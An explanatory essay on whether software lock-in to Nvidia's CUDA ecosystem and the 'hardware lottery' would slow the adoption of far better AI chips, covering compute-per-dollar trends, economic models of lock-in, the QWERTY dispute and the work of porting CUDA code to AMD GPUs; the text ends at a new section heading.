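# Software lock-in, the hardware lottery and the adoption of new computing technologies for AI

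## Compute per dollar, the software stack and the hardware lottery

Most modern AI models run on accelerators, chips that speed up the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs). They were first designed to draw video-game images, and they suit neural networks because they do thousands of small calculations at once. Nvidia accounts for over 90% of data-center GPU sales, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Programmers use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's platform of languages, compilers, libraries and tools.

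AI software, AI models and the skills of AI engineers have developed around this pairing for more than a decade, and much of that work would have to be adapted for a different chip. Lock-in occurs when users keep a technology because leaving it would cost more than a better alternative would save them. In AI, this means developers could keep buying GPUs for years even after somebody had built a far better device and proved that it was better.

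### Why a jump would matter

Compute per dollar is the amount of useful AI calculation that a dollar of hardware and running costs buys. It matters to developers because they have improved their models largely by using more computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research institute's dashboard on the inputs to AI, reports that the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute also makes up the majority of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When a dollar buys more compute, a company can train larger models or run more copies of its existing models without raising more money.

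Companies and governments already plan for chips to improve steadily. Companies design gigawatt-scale data centers, which take about two years to build, around the chips they expect to have, and governments base export rules on the same expectations. A sudden improvement would upset those plans, and whoever obtained the new device first could gain a lead that rivals would struggle to close by spending a little more.

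### How large a jump has to be

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of abrupt advances in past technology, defines a sudden advance, or discontinuity, as progress far above the earlier trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the advance came. In the survey's example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

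AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more "moderate" and one of a hundred years or more "large". Even the ten-year threshold is demanding, because AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes bigger jumps as rare on measures that people care about.

Compute per dollar grows by a percentage each year, so the sum uses logarithms. If the measure was last at $P_0$, a new device takes it to $P_1$ after $t$ years, and the earlier growth rate was $g$, then the discontinuity in years is

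$$D = \frac{\ln(P_1/P_0)}{\ln(1+g)} - t$$

For $D$ to reach ten, the device must stand $(1+g)^{10}$ times above the level that the trend would have reached by that date.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips is currently growing by about 49% a year. It divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar would grow about 54-fold in ten years. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, so a ten-year jump would deliver a larger gain in one step than Nvidia made over those nine years.

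The three-year record is short and uneven. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which gives a ten-year multiple of anywhere from about 22 to about 159. Longer records support the lower end. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2025 the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's top GPUs grew 69% a year and their price 23%, which implies that performance per dollar grew about 37% a year, or 24-fold in a decade. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), an older Epoch AI estimate, implies only 14-fold. Growth of 35% a year would give about 20-fold. A fair working range for the ten-year multiple is 20 to 50.

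A 54-fold gain equals about two and a half years of growth in training compute at the present pace, if the developer can get enough of the new devices and the power to run them. Other sources of progress are at least as strong. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that competition, hardware and better algorithms together cut the price of reaching a given benchmark score five- to tenfold a year. A 54-fold gain from hardware alone equals roughly two years of that decline, which is a large advance to get at once but would not transform the field.

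The choice of measure matters as much as the rate. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, has improved by only 5.6% a year per dollar in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data on top GPUs, so a device 1.7 times better on that measure would count as a ten-year jump. Epoch AI's figure is an average over what people bought, so a superb chip that nobody buys doesn't change it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* distinguishes between how much cotton a gin can clean under perfect laboratory conditions and how much users clean in a day. Lock-in affects the gap between two such measures.

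### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Neural networks spend much of their running time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A researcher can write one such multiplication as `C = torch.matmul(A, B)`. If both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, computing the result takes about 69 billion multiplications and as many additions. Several layers of software lie between this line of code and the circuits that do the arithmetic.

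The top layer is the framework, in which researchers write their models. The best-known framework is PyTorch, which by default works "eagerly", running one operation at a time. A component called the dispatcher passes each operation to code for the hardware that holds the data, so the researcher's line of code doesn't refer to a particular make of chip.

A researcher can also have PyTorch compile the model first. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and because PyTorch's compiler handles many operations together, it can merge some of them. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (Chu and Li, 2026) describes how different operations are handled. Small operations, such as adding two tables or rescaling one, go into merged programs in Triton, a language for GPU code that *PyGraph* (2025) credits to OpenAI. Matrix multiplication, the heaviest arithmetic,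 goes to a library that Nvidia's engineers tuned by hand.

That library, cuBLAS, is a collection of ready-made kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. It has many kernels for matrix multiplication alone, because the fastest method depends on the size of the matrices and the number format, and it uses built-in rules to choose among them.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *CUDA-L2* that the chosen kernel divides the matrices into tiles. Each group of threads on the GPU computes one tile of the answer. It copies the matching tiles of A and B from the GPU's large, slow main memory into a small, fast memory that the group shares, and from there into registers, the storage next to the arithmetic circuits. Tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply small matrices and add up the results, then process the data. The first tensor cores,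 in 2017, handled four-by-four matrices and each did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. The kernel repeats the copying and multiplying until the tile is complete, then writes it to main memory.

When a researcher switches chips, their line of code stays the same, but nearly everything beneath it changes. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has its own platform, ROCm, with counterparts to CUDA's compilers and libraries. These have to be well tuned themselves, because tuning for one chip design rarely carries over to another. Su and colleagues found that further tuning helped even on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, after five years of expert work on matrix multiplication, the most important operation in AI. They used a language model to write new kernels for 1,000 combinations of matrix sizes. The kernels ran 22% faster on average than PyTorch's standard call, and 11% faster than the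 best of up to 100 candidates from Nvidia's own library. A whole model would gain less, because it also performs other operations.

### Paper and delivered performance

A chip's delivered performance, the speed that real AI programs reach with the available software, can be far below its paper performance, the peak speed on its specification sheet.

*Investigating ET-SoC-1 Vector and Parallel Performance with sGEMM* (2026) reports matrix-multiplication speeds on a chip with 1,024 small computing cores. Each core can do 16 operations per clock cycle at 600 million cycles a second, so the chip's theoretical peak is 9,830 billion operations a second. A basic kernel reached 777 billion, or 8% of the peak, and a kernel built on the chip's special tensor instructions reached 2,676 billion, or 27%. With larger matrices, which overflowed into slower memory, the two fell to 546 and 1,849 billion.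 Better programming could close only part of the gap for the basic kernel, because it has to spend 28 of every 60 cycles on instructions other than the arithmetic being measured.

Memory sets another limit. AMD's *Understanding GPU performance* explains it with the roofline model, which compares the arithmetic a program does with the data it moves:

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak speed},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

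Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 1,400 operations per byte of data if each byte moves to or from memory only once, which is enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Multiplying one of these matrices by a single column takes about one operation per byte. A language model writing text for one user does mostly the second kind of work, so the circuits sit idle while data arrives. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the 16-bit speed of top GPUs has grown 30% a year faster than their memory bandwidth, so the problem is getting worse.

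Chip makers know that a chip's theoretical peak speed is misleading. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's engineering blog, describes two other measures alongside it, the best sustained speed over a range of matrix sizes and the typical speed on a representative set that the testers fix in advance. Peak figures can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

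Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year is in paper performance, so the size of any jump also depends on how much of that performance programs can use. Suppose a new device has 54 times the paper performance per dollar of a GPU, and that programs reach half of the GPU's peak but only 8% of the new device's. The delivered advantage is then under ninefold, or about five and a half years of progress at the trend rate. If better kernels raise the 8% to 27% on the same hardware, the advantage becomes 29-fold, or eight and a half years.

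### The hardware lottery

Software influences research as well as hardware purchases. In 2020 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker argues that general-purpose processors got faster so reliably, for so long, that chip makers had little reason to risk specialized designs. Researchers came to treat hardware as a given, and the people who worked on chips, software and algorithms collaborated less. Ideas that ran badly on existing machines looked like bad ideas. Her main example is neural networks, which were held back for decades until chips could multiply matrices in parallel. Programming languages also influenced which ideas succeeded. LISP and Prolog, which AI researchers favored until the mid-1990s,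 made logical rules easy to write and neural networks cumbersome. Hooker thinks specialized AI chips make the hardware lottery worse, because they cut the cost of matrix multiplication and so raise the relative cost of trying anything else. She proposes making new combinations of hardware, software and algorithms cheaper and quicker to explore.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind take up the argument on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. They write that nothing supports unfamiliar hardware because nobody uses it, and that this lack of support keeps people from using it. They also give the opposing case, which draws on the view of Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that the methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the end. By that standard, matrix multiplication won fairly. Concentrating on one kind of machine also lets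 everyone's improvements accumulate.

It is hard to show from the winners alone that another idea lost the hardware lottery. One has to know how that idea would have done on hardware that suited it, and in most cases nobody has built that hardware. Neural networks are a persuasive example because suitable hardware eventually became available. Today's neglected ideas have not had that test, and some of them are probably just worse.

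Lock-in affects people's choice of hardware and is distinct from the hardware lottery, which affects which research ideas succeed. A company could escape lock-in to Nvidia by replacing all its Nvidia GPUs with AMD's while its researchers still pursued only ideas that reduce to matrix multiplication. The two effects reinforce each other, since models that suit GPUs give people reason to buy more GPUs.

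### Three moves away from Nvidia's GPUs

The cost of switching depends on how much the new device differs from the old one. The smallest change is to another vendor's GPU, usually AMD's. The chip works in much the same way, and most of the labour goes into libraries and kernels. But results do not match to the last digit. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2026) found that matrix circuits round and add numbers differently across vendors, and across generations from the same vendor, and that no software setting can remove the differences. If a model behaves slightly differently on the new chip, an engineer therefore has to work out whether the cause is a bug or the rounding.

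Moving to another digital matrix chip, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, is a bigger change. These chips still multiply matrices in ordinary digital arithmetic, so a trained model can usually move to them unchanged. But their memory and circuits are laid out differently from a GPU's, so CUDA kernels are of little use on them. Engineers must write new kernels or rely on the chip maker's compiler.

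The hardest move is to another computing paradigm, a different physical and logical way of computing. Analog chips represent numbers as voltages or currents, photonic chips compute with light, and neuromorphic chips imitate the pulses of nerve cells. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) treats the hardware lottery as a reason to make this move deliberately, designing algorithms and circuits together down to the physics of the device. That approach may require changing the kernels, the compiler and perhaps the model itself all at once.

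The possible gains from new hardware probably rise with the difficulty of adopting it. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. That comparison overstates the TPU's advantage because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than a market price. A factor of 2.5 equals a little over two years of progress at the trend rate. A twenty- to fiftyfold jump seems unlikely to come from rearranging digital silicon that rival designers buy from the same few factories. It is more likely to come from a new computing paradigm, for which software written for GPUs is least useful.

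## Why buyers stay with an established technology when a better one exists

A buyer who is considering a new device has to weigh its savings against the cost of moving to it. Suppose a company spends $S$ a year on compute and plans ahead for $T$ years. The new device has $k$ times the paper performance per dollar of the company's present chips, and the available software delivers a share $u$ of that advantage. Each dollar then buys $k \times u$ times as much useful calculation as before, so the same work costs $S/(k \times u)$ a year. The company saves money by switching if

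$$S \times T \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{k \times u}\right) > C$$

where $C$ is the switching cost, including the work of rewriting and testing programs, staff training and the risk of delay. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of online reading notes, gives the general rule in terms of present value: the discounted gain from the new technology must exceed the switching cost. The formula above leaves out discounting, which makes little difference over two or three years.

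A hypothetical small buyer spends $10 million a year and plans two years ahead. A new device is three times better on paper, but with the available software it achieves only 40% of that, so its actual advantage is 1.2-fold. Switching would save the buyer about $3.3 million over the two years but cost $20 million, so it keeps its old chips. At that rate, it would need 12 years to recover the switching cost.

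Better software would help a good deal, but not enough. This table gives the same company's two-year savings for three devices.

| Paper advantage ($k$) | Share software must deliver to match the old chip | Saving if $u$ = 0.4 | Saving if $u$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | –$13.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 3 times | 33% | $3.3 million | $11.7 million |
| 30 times | 3.3% | $18.3 million | $19.2 million |

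None of the savings reaches $20 million, because the company spends only $20 million on compute in two years. Even a free device wouldn't repay the cost of switching in that time. The rule understates the appeal of a very good device because it counts only savings on work the company already does. A developer who wants to train a much larger model would value the extra compute more highly. The formula would also give a different answer for a frontier laboratory that spends billions a year.

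Both $u$ and $C$ depend on what other buyers do, because programmers write tools for chips that many people own. If every small buyer moved to the threefold device, $u$ might rise to 0.8 and shared tools might cut $C$ to $5 million. Each company would then spend $5 million to save $11.7 million. A company that moves alone spends $20 million to save $3.3 million, so each would lose by going first even though all would gain by switching together.

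### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology has increasing returns if each adoption makes it more valuable to the next adopter. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied the consequences in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of the 1989 article that made the idea of lock-in famous. His main example of increasing returns is learning, because people find out how to improve a technology as they use it.

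In the model, buyers choose between two new technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose one on arrival and keep it. Half the buyers, type R, prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each buyer picks the technology that is worth more to them. A technology's worth to a buyer depends on the buyer's own taste and on how many people have already adopted it.

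Suppose an R buyer gets 10 from technology A and 5 from technology B, while an S buyer gets 5 from A and 14 from B. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 2 to its payoff. B is worth more on average, 9.5 against 7.5. At first each type buys the technology it prefers, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. If A gets five adoptions ahead, its lead is worth 10, which outweighs an S buyer's preference of 9 for B, and S buyers start to choose A too. If B gets three ahead, its lead is worth 6, which outweighs an R buyer's preference of 5 for A, and R buyers start to choose B. Every later buyer then makes the same choice, so the lead can only grow.

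The contest starts five steps from A's threshold and three from B's, so the standard gambler's ruin formula gives A a 3/8 chance of taking the whole market, even though A is worth less on average. The contest lasts only 15 purchases on average, and the outcome depends entirely on which buyers happen to arrive early.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on its timing. At the start, a subsidy of 6 on each purchase of B would persuade every buyer to choose B. Once A leads by 50, even S buyers get 91 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 50 would not change anyone's choice.

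In Arthur's simple model, buyers can't wait or look ahead, and nobody owns either technology or sets its price. Lock-in also requires returns to keep growing. If the gains from learning run out, the two technologies can share the market.

### Typists, software and expectations

The theory's best-known example comes from David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop the type bars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rival makers soon offered other layouts, and some built machines without type bars. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, typists learned it on Remington's layout. This gave employers a reason to buy keyboards with that layout, which in turn gave more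 typists a reason to learn it. QWERTY became the standard in the 1890s, just as engineers were solving the jamming problem that had led to it.

David emphasizes that changing a machine's keys became cheaper for manufacturers, while retraining the growing number of typists became more expensive. Makers of rival machines therefore adopted QWERTY. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. A company that pays engineers to learn an unfamiliar chip also risks losing them to another firm.

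Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described such ties as network effects. A telephone has a direct network effect, because each new subscriber is another person to call. A computer has an indirect one, because programmers write more software for machines that sell well. AI chips belong with computers. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers will pay extra for a product with a large expected network, by an amount $v(y)$ that rises with the network's size $y$. Two incompatible products can then sell side by side only if their prices satisfy

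$$p_1 - v(y_1) = p_2 - v(y_2)$$

A newcomer with a small expected network must undercut the incumbent's price by the full difference in $v$, even if the products are otherwise equally good. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which can make it dominant. The model also explains why firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, sometimes at society's expense, while firms with small networks favor it.

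Even buyers who agree that a new standard is better may each wait for someone else to switch first. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, traced this delay, which they called "excess inertia", to the transition, when early adopters bear most of the disadvantages of being incompatible with everyone else. Users may also abandon the old standard too readily, because those who stay with it are stranded as others leave. An incumbent can prevent this with a well-timed price cut, and even a temporary cut may keep a newcomer out for good.

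Contracts could in principle solve the problem by having later users compensate the pioneers. However, *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, points out that a contract usually covers only one seller and one user. It also describes lock-in as "seldom absolute". If buyers choose in turn and all of them would gain from the change, the last buyer will follow the rest. The second-to-last buyer can count on that, and the same reasoning extends back to the first buyer, who can safely switch. This depends on each buyer trusting all the later ones to follow, and it doesn't guarantee a good outcome when buyers want different things.

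Rapid growth also helps newcomers, because they can sell to people who have not yet bought anything. If AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, chips that nobody has bought yet will make up more than 60% of the capacity in use a year from now. Owning older chips is therefore a fairly weak reason to stay with an established technology. But many of the buyers will be companies that already have programs and staff suited to the older chips.

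### The dispute over QWERTY

David's claim that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard relied on a US Navy experiment from the 1940s. According to the Navy, typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, would repay the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

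*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the flaws in the Navy's report. Fourteen typists who moved to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average over the first four tests with its average over the last four. Using an average for the QWERTY group's starting score was enough to cut its measured gain by almost half. Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later investigator reported that he had run the experiment.

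Earle Strong carried out a more careful test of the Dvorak keyboard for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who received further training on QWERTY. Twenty people is a small sample, but studies of hand and finger movements also found a difference of only a few percentage points between the keyboards. QWERTY's survival is therefore poor evidence that buyers get locked into a much worse technology.

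Liebowitz and Margolis also argue, in *Path Dependence* (1998), that any large gain from switching to a better technology is a profit opportunity. The technology's owner can offer early adopters a discount, and a big user can switch without waiting for anybody else. If retraining typists had paid for itself in ten days, employers with large typing pools would have been turning down a return of 2,200% a year, which is hard to believe.

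A table in Arthur's 1989 article shows how buyers can stay with the worse technology. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Buyers who consider only today's payoff all choose A, although B's payoff would be higher after 30 adoptions. A new device with immature software is in B's position because its first buyers get less from it than from the established device, even if it would be better once widely adopted.

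To change the outcome in the table, B's owner would have to pay the first buyer 6, the next 5.7, and so on until the payoffs matched after 20 purchases, for a total of 63. The first 100 buyers would gain 390 more in total with B than with A, so the owner would profit if it could recover just a fifth of that gain through later prices. If 100 people have already chosen A, however, the payments would total about 435, and the next 100 buyers would do worse with B than with A. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument works best when the better technology arrives early or its owner can afford to wait.

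They add that home video users moved to VHS, which could record for longer, even though the rival Beta format had a two-year head start. Laboratory evidence also supports them. In a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), participants never stayed with an inferior product. But a laboratory session can't reproduce the years of accumulated software and training that keep buyers from switching.

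Proven cases of buyers staying with a worse technology are rare, perhaps partly because they are hard to prove. Arthur observes that gasoline cars gained a small lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, and that later engineering studies suggested steam could have matched them. Nobody put as much work into steam, so there was never a fair comparison. The hardware lottery makes fair comparison difficult for the same reason. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and computer searches to examine QWERTY's origins, and strongly supported David's position.

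The two sides also mean different things by lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis apply the term only when people know of a better alternative and could switch without great expense. They accept that past choices often leave people with technologies that are costly to replace, but they don't consider this a market failure. The small buyer in the example above is making a sensible decision. Whether the decision is sensible hardly matters for a forecast of compute per dollar, because buyers who stay for good reasons slow the adoption of a new device just as much as buyers who are waiting for one another.

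### Devices that are 1.5, 3 and 30 times better

If a device is 1.5 times as good as a GPU on paper, both David and Liebowitz and Margolis would expect most existing users to stay with GPUs. If software delivers only 40% of the device's paper performance, the device is 0.6 times as good as a GPU. Even with better software, Liebowitz and Margolis would consider the gain too small to justify switching, while David would worry that users might permanently miss a worthwhile improvement. The keyboard dispute is about differences of this size. Even Apple's advertising, which David quotes, promised only that Dvorak was 20–40% faster.

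Arthur and David would disagree most with Liebowitz and Margolis about a device with a threefold advantage over the incumbent's. On Arthur's and David's reasoning, the device would struggle to attract enough users to get good software. If its advantage in practice were only 1.2-fold, the incumbent could also cancel it out by cutting prices by a sixth. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the device's owner to pay for the missing software and subsidize the first customers until the device caught on. This seems plausible if the owner is rich and expects to stay ahead for several years, but doubtful for a start-up whose rivals improve their chips every year.

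On either view, a device that is 30 times better should win. With $u$ at 0.4, it would still deliver a twelvefold advantage, and an incumbent would have to cut its prices by more than 90% to match it. Increasing returns protect an old technology only until a newcomer's advantage outweighs everything the old one has gained from its users. The remaining dispute is over how long the change would take. At $u$ = 0.4, the small buyer would recover its $20 million in a little over two years. But if the device uses a new computing paradigm, $u$ could start below 3.3%, and the device would then be worse than a GPU until somebody had paid for new software. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the potential profit to attract that money quickly. Arthur warns that the eventual payoff from an undeveloped technology is hard to judge in advance, so investors could hesitate even after engineers had proved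 that the hardware worked.

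## CUDA, its compilers and the engineers trained on them

Before 2007, scientists who wanted to calculate on a graphics chip had to represent their problem as an image, with numbers stored as colors. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let them program its GPUs in an extended version of the C language. The software was free and ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a student could learn it at home. Nvidia has added to it ever since, so a company that wants to sell its own accelerators to CUDA users now has to reproduce several large pieces of software or persuade those users to do without them.

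### What a rival has to reproduce

| Part of CUDA | What programmers use it for | AMD's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| nvcc | Compiling CUDA code for Nvidia's GPUs | hipcc and amdclang++ |
| cuBLAS | Multiplying matrices | hipBLAS |
| cuDNN | Other common neural-network operations, such as convolution | MIOpen |
| NCCL | Moving data between GPUs | RCCL |
| Nsight and cuda-gdb | Finding slow code and bugs | ROCm's profilers and debugger |

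CUDA code is mostly ordinary C++, but no independent standard defines Nvidia's additions. Kitching and van Dongen (2026) point out in *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms* that, in practice, CUDA is whatever Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, accepts. They work for Spectral Compute, a small British company whose SCALE compiler turns CUDA code into programs for AMD's GPUs. In one of their examples, nvcc accepts a program that gives a variable in a GPU's shared memory a starting value of 2, but silently discards that value. Working programs can come to depend on such quirks, so a rival compiler has to reproduce nvcc's mistakes as well as its documented behavior.

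Many CUDA programs also contain passages in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, which programmers insert to gain speed. Tools that only rename CUDA's functions don't translate these passages. A full compiler can, though not always instruction for instruction. SCALE, for example, uses two AMD instructions to replace one Nvidia instruction that combines three inputs.

The libraries are harder to match, because their value comes from tuning. A kernel that splits its output into 20 tiles takes two full rounds on a chip with ten processing units, but three on a chip with eight, with half the units idle in the last round. The best tile size therefore depends on the chip as well as the matrix. AMD's library used to choose kernels from a table of those that performed best on representative matrices. That failed for Meta's recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements for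 users and multiply matrices of thousands of different shapes.

Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, describe how engineers from Meta and AMD replaced the table with a formula. For each possible tile size, it estimates

$$\text{time} = \text{rounds} \times \left(\text{first load} + \text{steps} \times \max(\text{arithmetic},\ \text{memory}) + \text{final store}\right)$$

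and the library picks the size with the lowest estimate. On average, the chosen kernels ran at 93% of the speed of the best ones that exhaustive testing could find. Even so, the engineers still consider Nvidia's cuBLAS more mature on irregular shapes.

NCCL matters most in training, where many GPUs must constantly exchange results. One of its fast methods sends data in blocks of 128 bytes. AMD's GPUs handle memory in lines of 64 bytes, so they split each block in two. The engineers designed a 64-byte packet instead, with 56 bytes of data and 8 bytes that the receiver checks to confirm the data has arrived. This doubled the speed of two common kinds of exchange. Together with other changes, it raised AMD's library from about half of NCCL's speed to within 10–15% of it.

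SCALE shows roughly how far a small company can get by rewriting CUDA from scratch. According to Kitching and van Dongen, it covers all of cuBLAS, 90% of the functions that ordinary programs use to control the GPU, and 70% of a lower-level set. Their list leaves out cuDNN and NCCL, which AI developers rely on heavily.

Profilers show engineers where a kernel wastes time, for instance by waiting for memory. They read counters inside the chip, so a rival can't copy Nvidia's profilers and has to build its own. Engineers with poor profilers must find the cause of a slow kernel by trial and error.

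CUDA's age also helps Nvidia. A compiled program can include its PTX code, which Nvidia's driver translates for chips released after the program was written. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the license for the current version, states that the company "generally maintains compatibility between versions" but reserves the right to break it. A rival has to support old programs and keep up with each new release.

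The last part is code that Nvidia didn't write. *CASS* (2025), a project on translating GPU programs, reports that a large public collection of source code called The Stack holds nearly 200,000 CUDA files and no AMD equivalents. Companies have much more CUDA code that isn't public. A rival can build its own libraries, but it needs its customers' help to rewrite their programs.

### When 32 threads become 64

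A GPU runs its threads in groups, and all the threads in a group carry out the same instruction at once. Nvidia calls these groups warps, and they have 32 threads on all its GPUs. AMD calls them wavefronts, and they have 64 threads on its data-center GPUs. AMD's *C++ language extensions*, part of its programming manual, gives 32 for some of its other designs, so the group size a program runs with can differ even among AMD's own chips.

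The difference affects a common task, finding the largest of a set of numbers. Each thread holds one number. It compares its number with the one held 16 places away and keeps the larger, then does the same at distances of 8, 4, 2 and 1. After these five steps, every thread in the warp holds the largest of the 32 numbers. For 64 numbers, two warps take five steps each and the program combines their results.

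If a programmer moves this code to an AMD data-center GPU and still starts the threads in blocks of 32, each block occupies a wavefront with room for 64 threads, leaving half of it idle. Processing 64 values then takes two wavefronts and ten steps in total, plus the work of combining their results. Code written for 64 threads would start by comparing values 32 places apart and finish in six steps on one wavefront. Both versions give the right answer. *Different warp size in AMD/ROCM*, a developer's note on a software project, quotes a warning in AMD's documentation that code written for 32 threads will use "only half of the machine resources".

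llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, had this problem. *Start work on wave 64 optimizeation* (IMbackK, 2025) began to fix it in January 2025. The old loop always started at a distance of 16, while the new one, in *HIP: Prepare reduction operators for wave 64*, starts at half the group's width. The change is tiny, but a programmer has to find every place that needs it.

Other code gives wrong answers because it assumes that a warp has 32 threads. CUDA's vote operations test a condition in each thread of a warp, and programmers often store the results in a 32-bit number, with one bit for each thread. A wavefront has 64 threads, so half of the results are lost. SCALE can avoid this by running two 32-thread warps side by side in each wavefront. Alternatively, it can treat all 64 threads as one warp and warn the programmer about suspicious numbers.

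Correcting the width still leaves the problem of branches. If some threads in a group need one branch of a program and the rest need another, the group has to run both, and each thread sits idle during the branch it doesn't need. Suppose one thread in 50, at random, needs a slow branch. A group of 32 will contain at least one such thread 48% of the time, and a group of 64 will contain one 73% of the time. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026), on adapting a data library for particle physics to AMD's GPUs, puts the penalty for a divided wavefront at about twice that for a divided warp. A kernel that has enough registers on an Nvidia GPU can also run out of them on an AMD one, and neither problem is visible in the source code.

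### Translating CUDA programs

AMD's main answer is HIP, a language that closely resembles CUDA. Many commands differ only in their prefix, so `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, becomes `hipMalloc`. AMD's HIPIFY tools make such changes automatically. hipify-perl replaces patterns of text, while hipify-clang analyzes the program's structure first, which makes it more reliable.

AMD (2026) tested HIPIFY on a 659-line program that combines signals from many antennas. Up to 81% of the original code stayed the same, so at least 125 lines changed. The test is encouraging because the program included warp-level operations and PTX. But it is AMD's own test of a very small program, and the share of unchanged code doesn't measure how fast the ported program runs.

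Translation can also leave a project with two versions to maintain, one in CUDA and one in HIP. *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability of FFT-Based GPU-Accelerated Algorithms for Block-Triangular Toeplitz Matrices* (2025) describes a project whose developers avoid this by keeping only the CUDA version and running HIPIFY each time they build the program for AMD. They still had to write a custom replacement for one part to make it fast.

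HIP works as well as it does because AMD's GPUs resemble Nvidia's. *HPCTransCompile* (2025) explains that converting CUDA programs to run on ordinary processors takes more than renaming commands. A CUDA program describes what each of a great many threads does, whereas a program for an ordinary processor usually splits into a few threads and later rejoins them. A photonic or analog chip may have no threads at all, so its maker could hardly use HIPIFY.

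Translation layers work on programs that are already compiled, so users don't need the source code or the original developer's help. The idea goes back at least to GPU Ocelot in 2009. The best-known current example, ZLUDA, intercepts a program's calls to CUDA and translates its PTX for AMD's GPUs while it runs. Matthew Ireland of Spectral Compute writes in *Unpacking SCALE* (2024) that the translated program can't quite match one compiled directly for the chip, and that ZLUDA's method of inserting itself into other programs can be fragile and trigger antivirus software. Intel and AMD had both been involved in the project, but AMD later made a legal claim on its code, and ZLUDA's developer had to rewrite it.

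Nvidia's license creates another risk because it forbids users to reverse engineer the output of its tools to translate it for other companies' chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the ban had been in the online terms since 2021 and that Nvidia later added it to the license installed with CUDA 11.6 and later. The license also lets people develop applications with the toolkit "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Nvidia may end the license of anyone who joins a legal case against it over the toolkit.

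These terms threaten ZLUDA most directly, because it translates compiled programs. Spectral Compute tried to avoid them by building SCALE without any Nvidia tools and compiling from the original source code. HIP also starts from source code, but hipify-clang needs files from Nvidia's toolkit to analyze a program. It is uncertain how far a court would enforce the license in such a case, so a large company's lawyers may prefer to avoid the risk.

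### Languages that run on any chip

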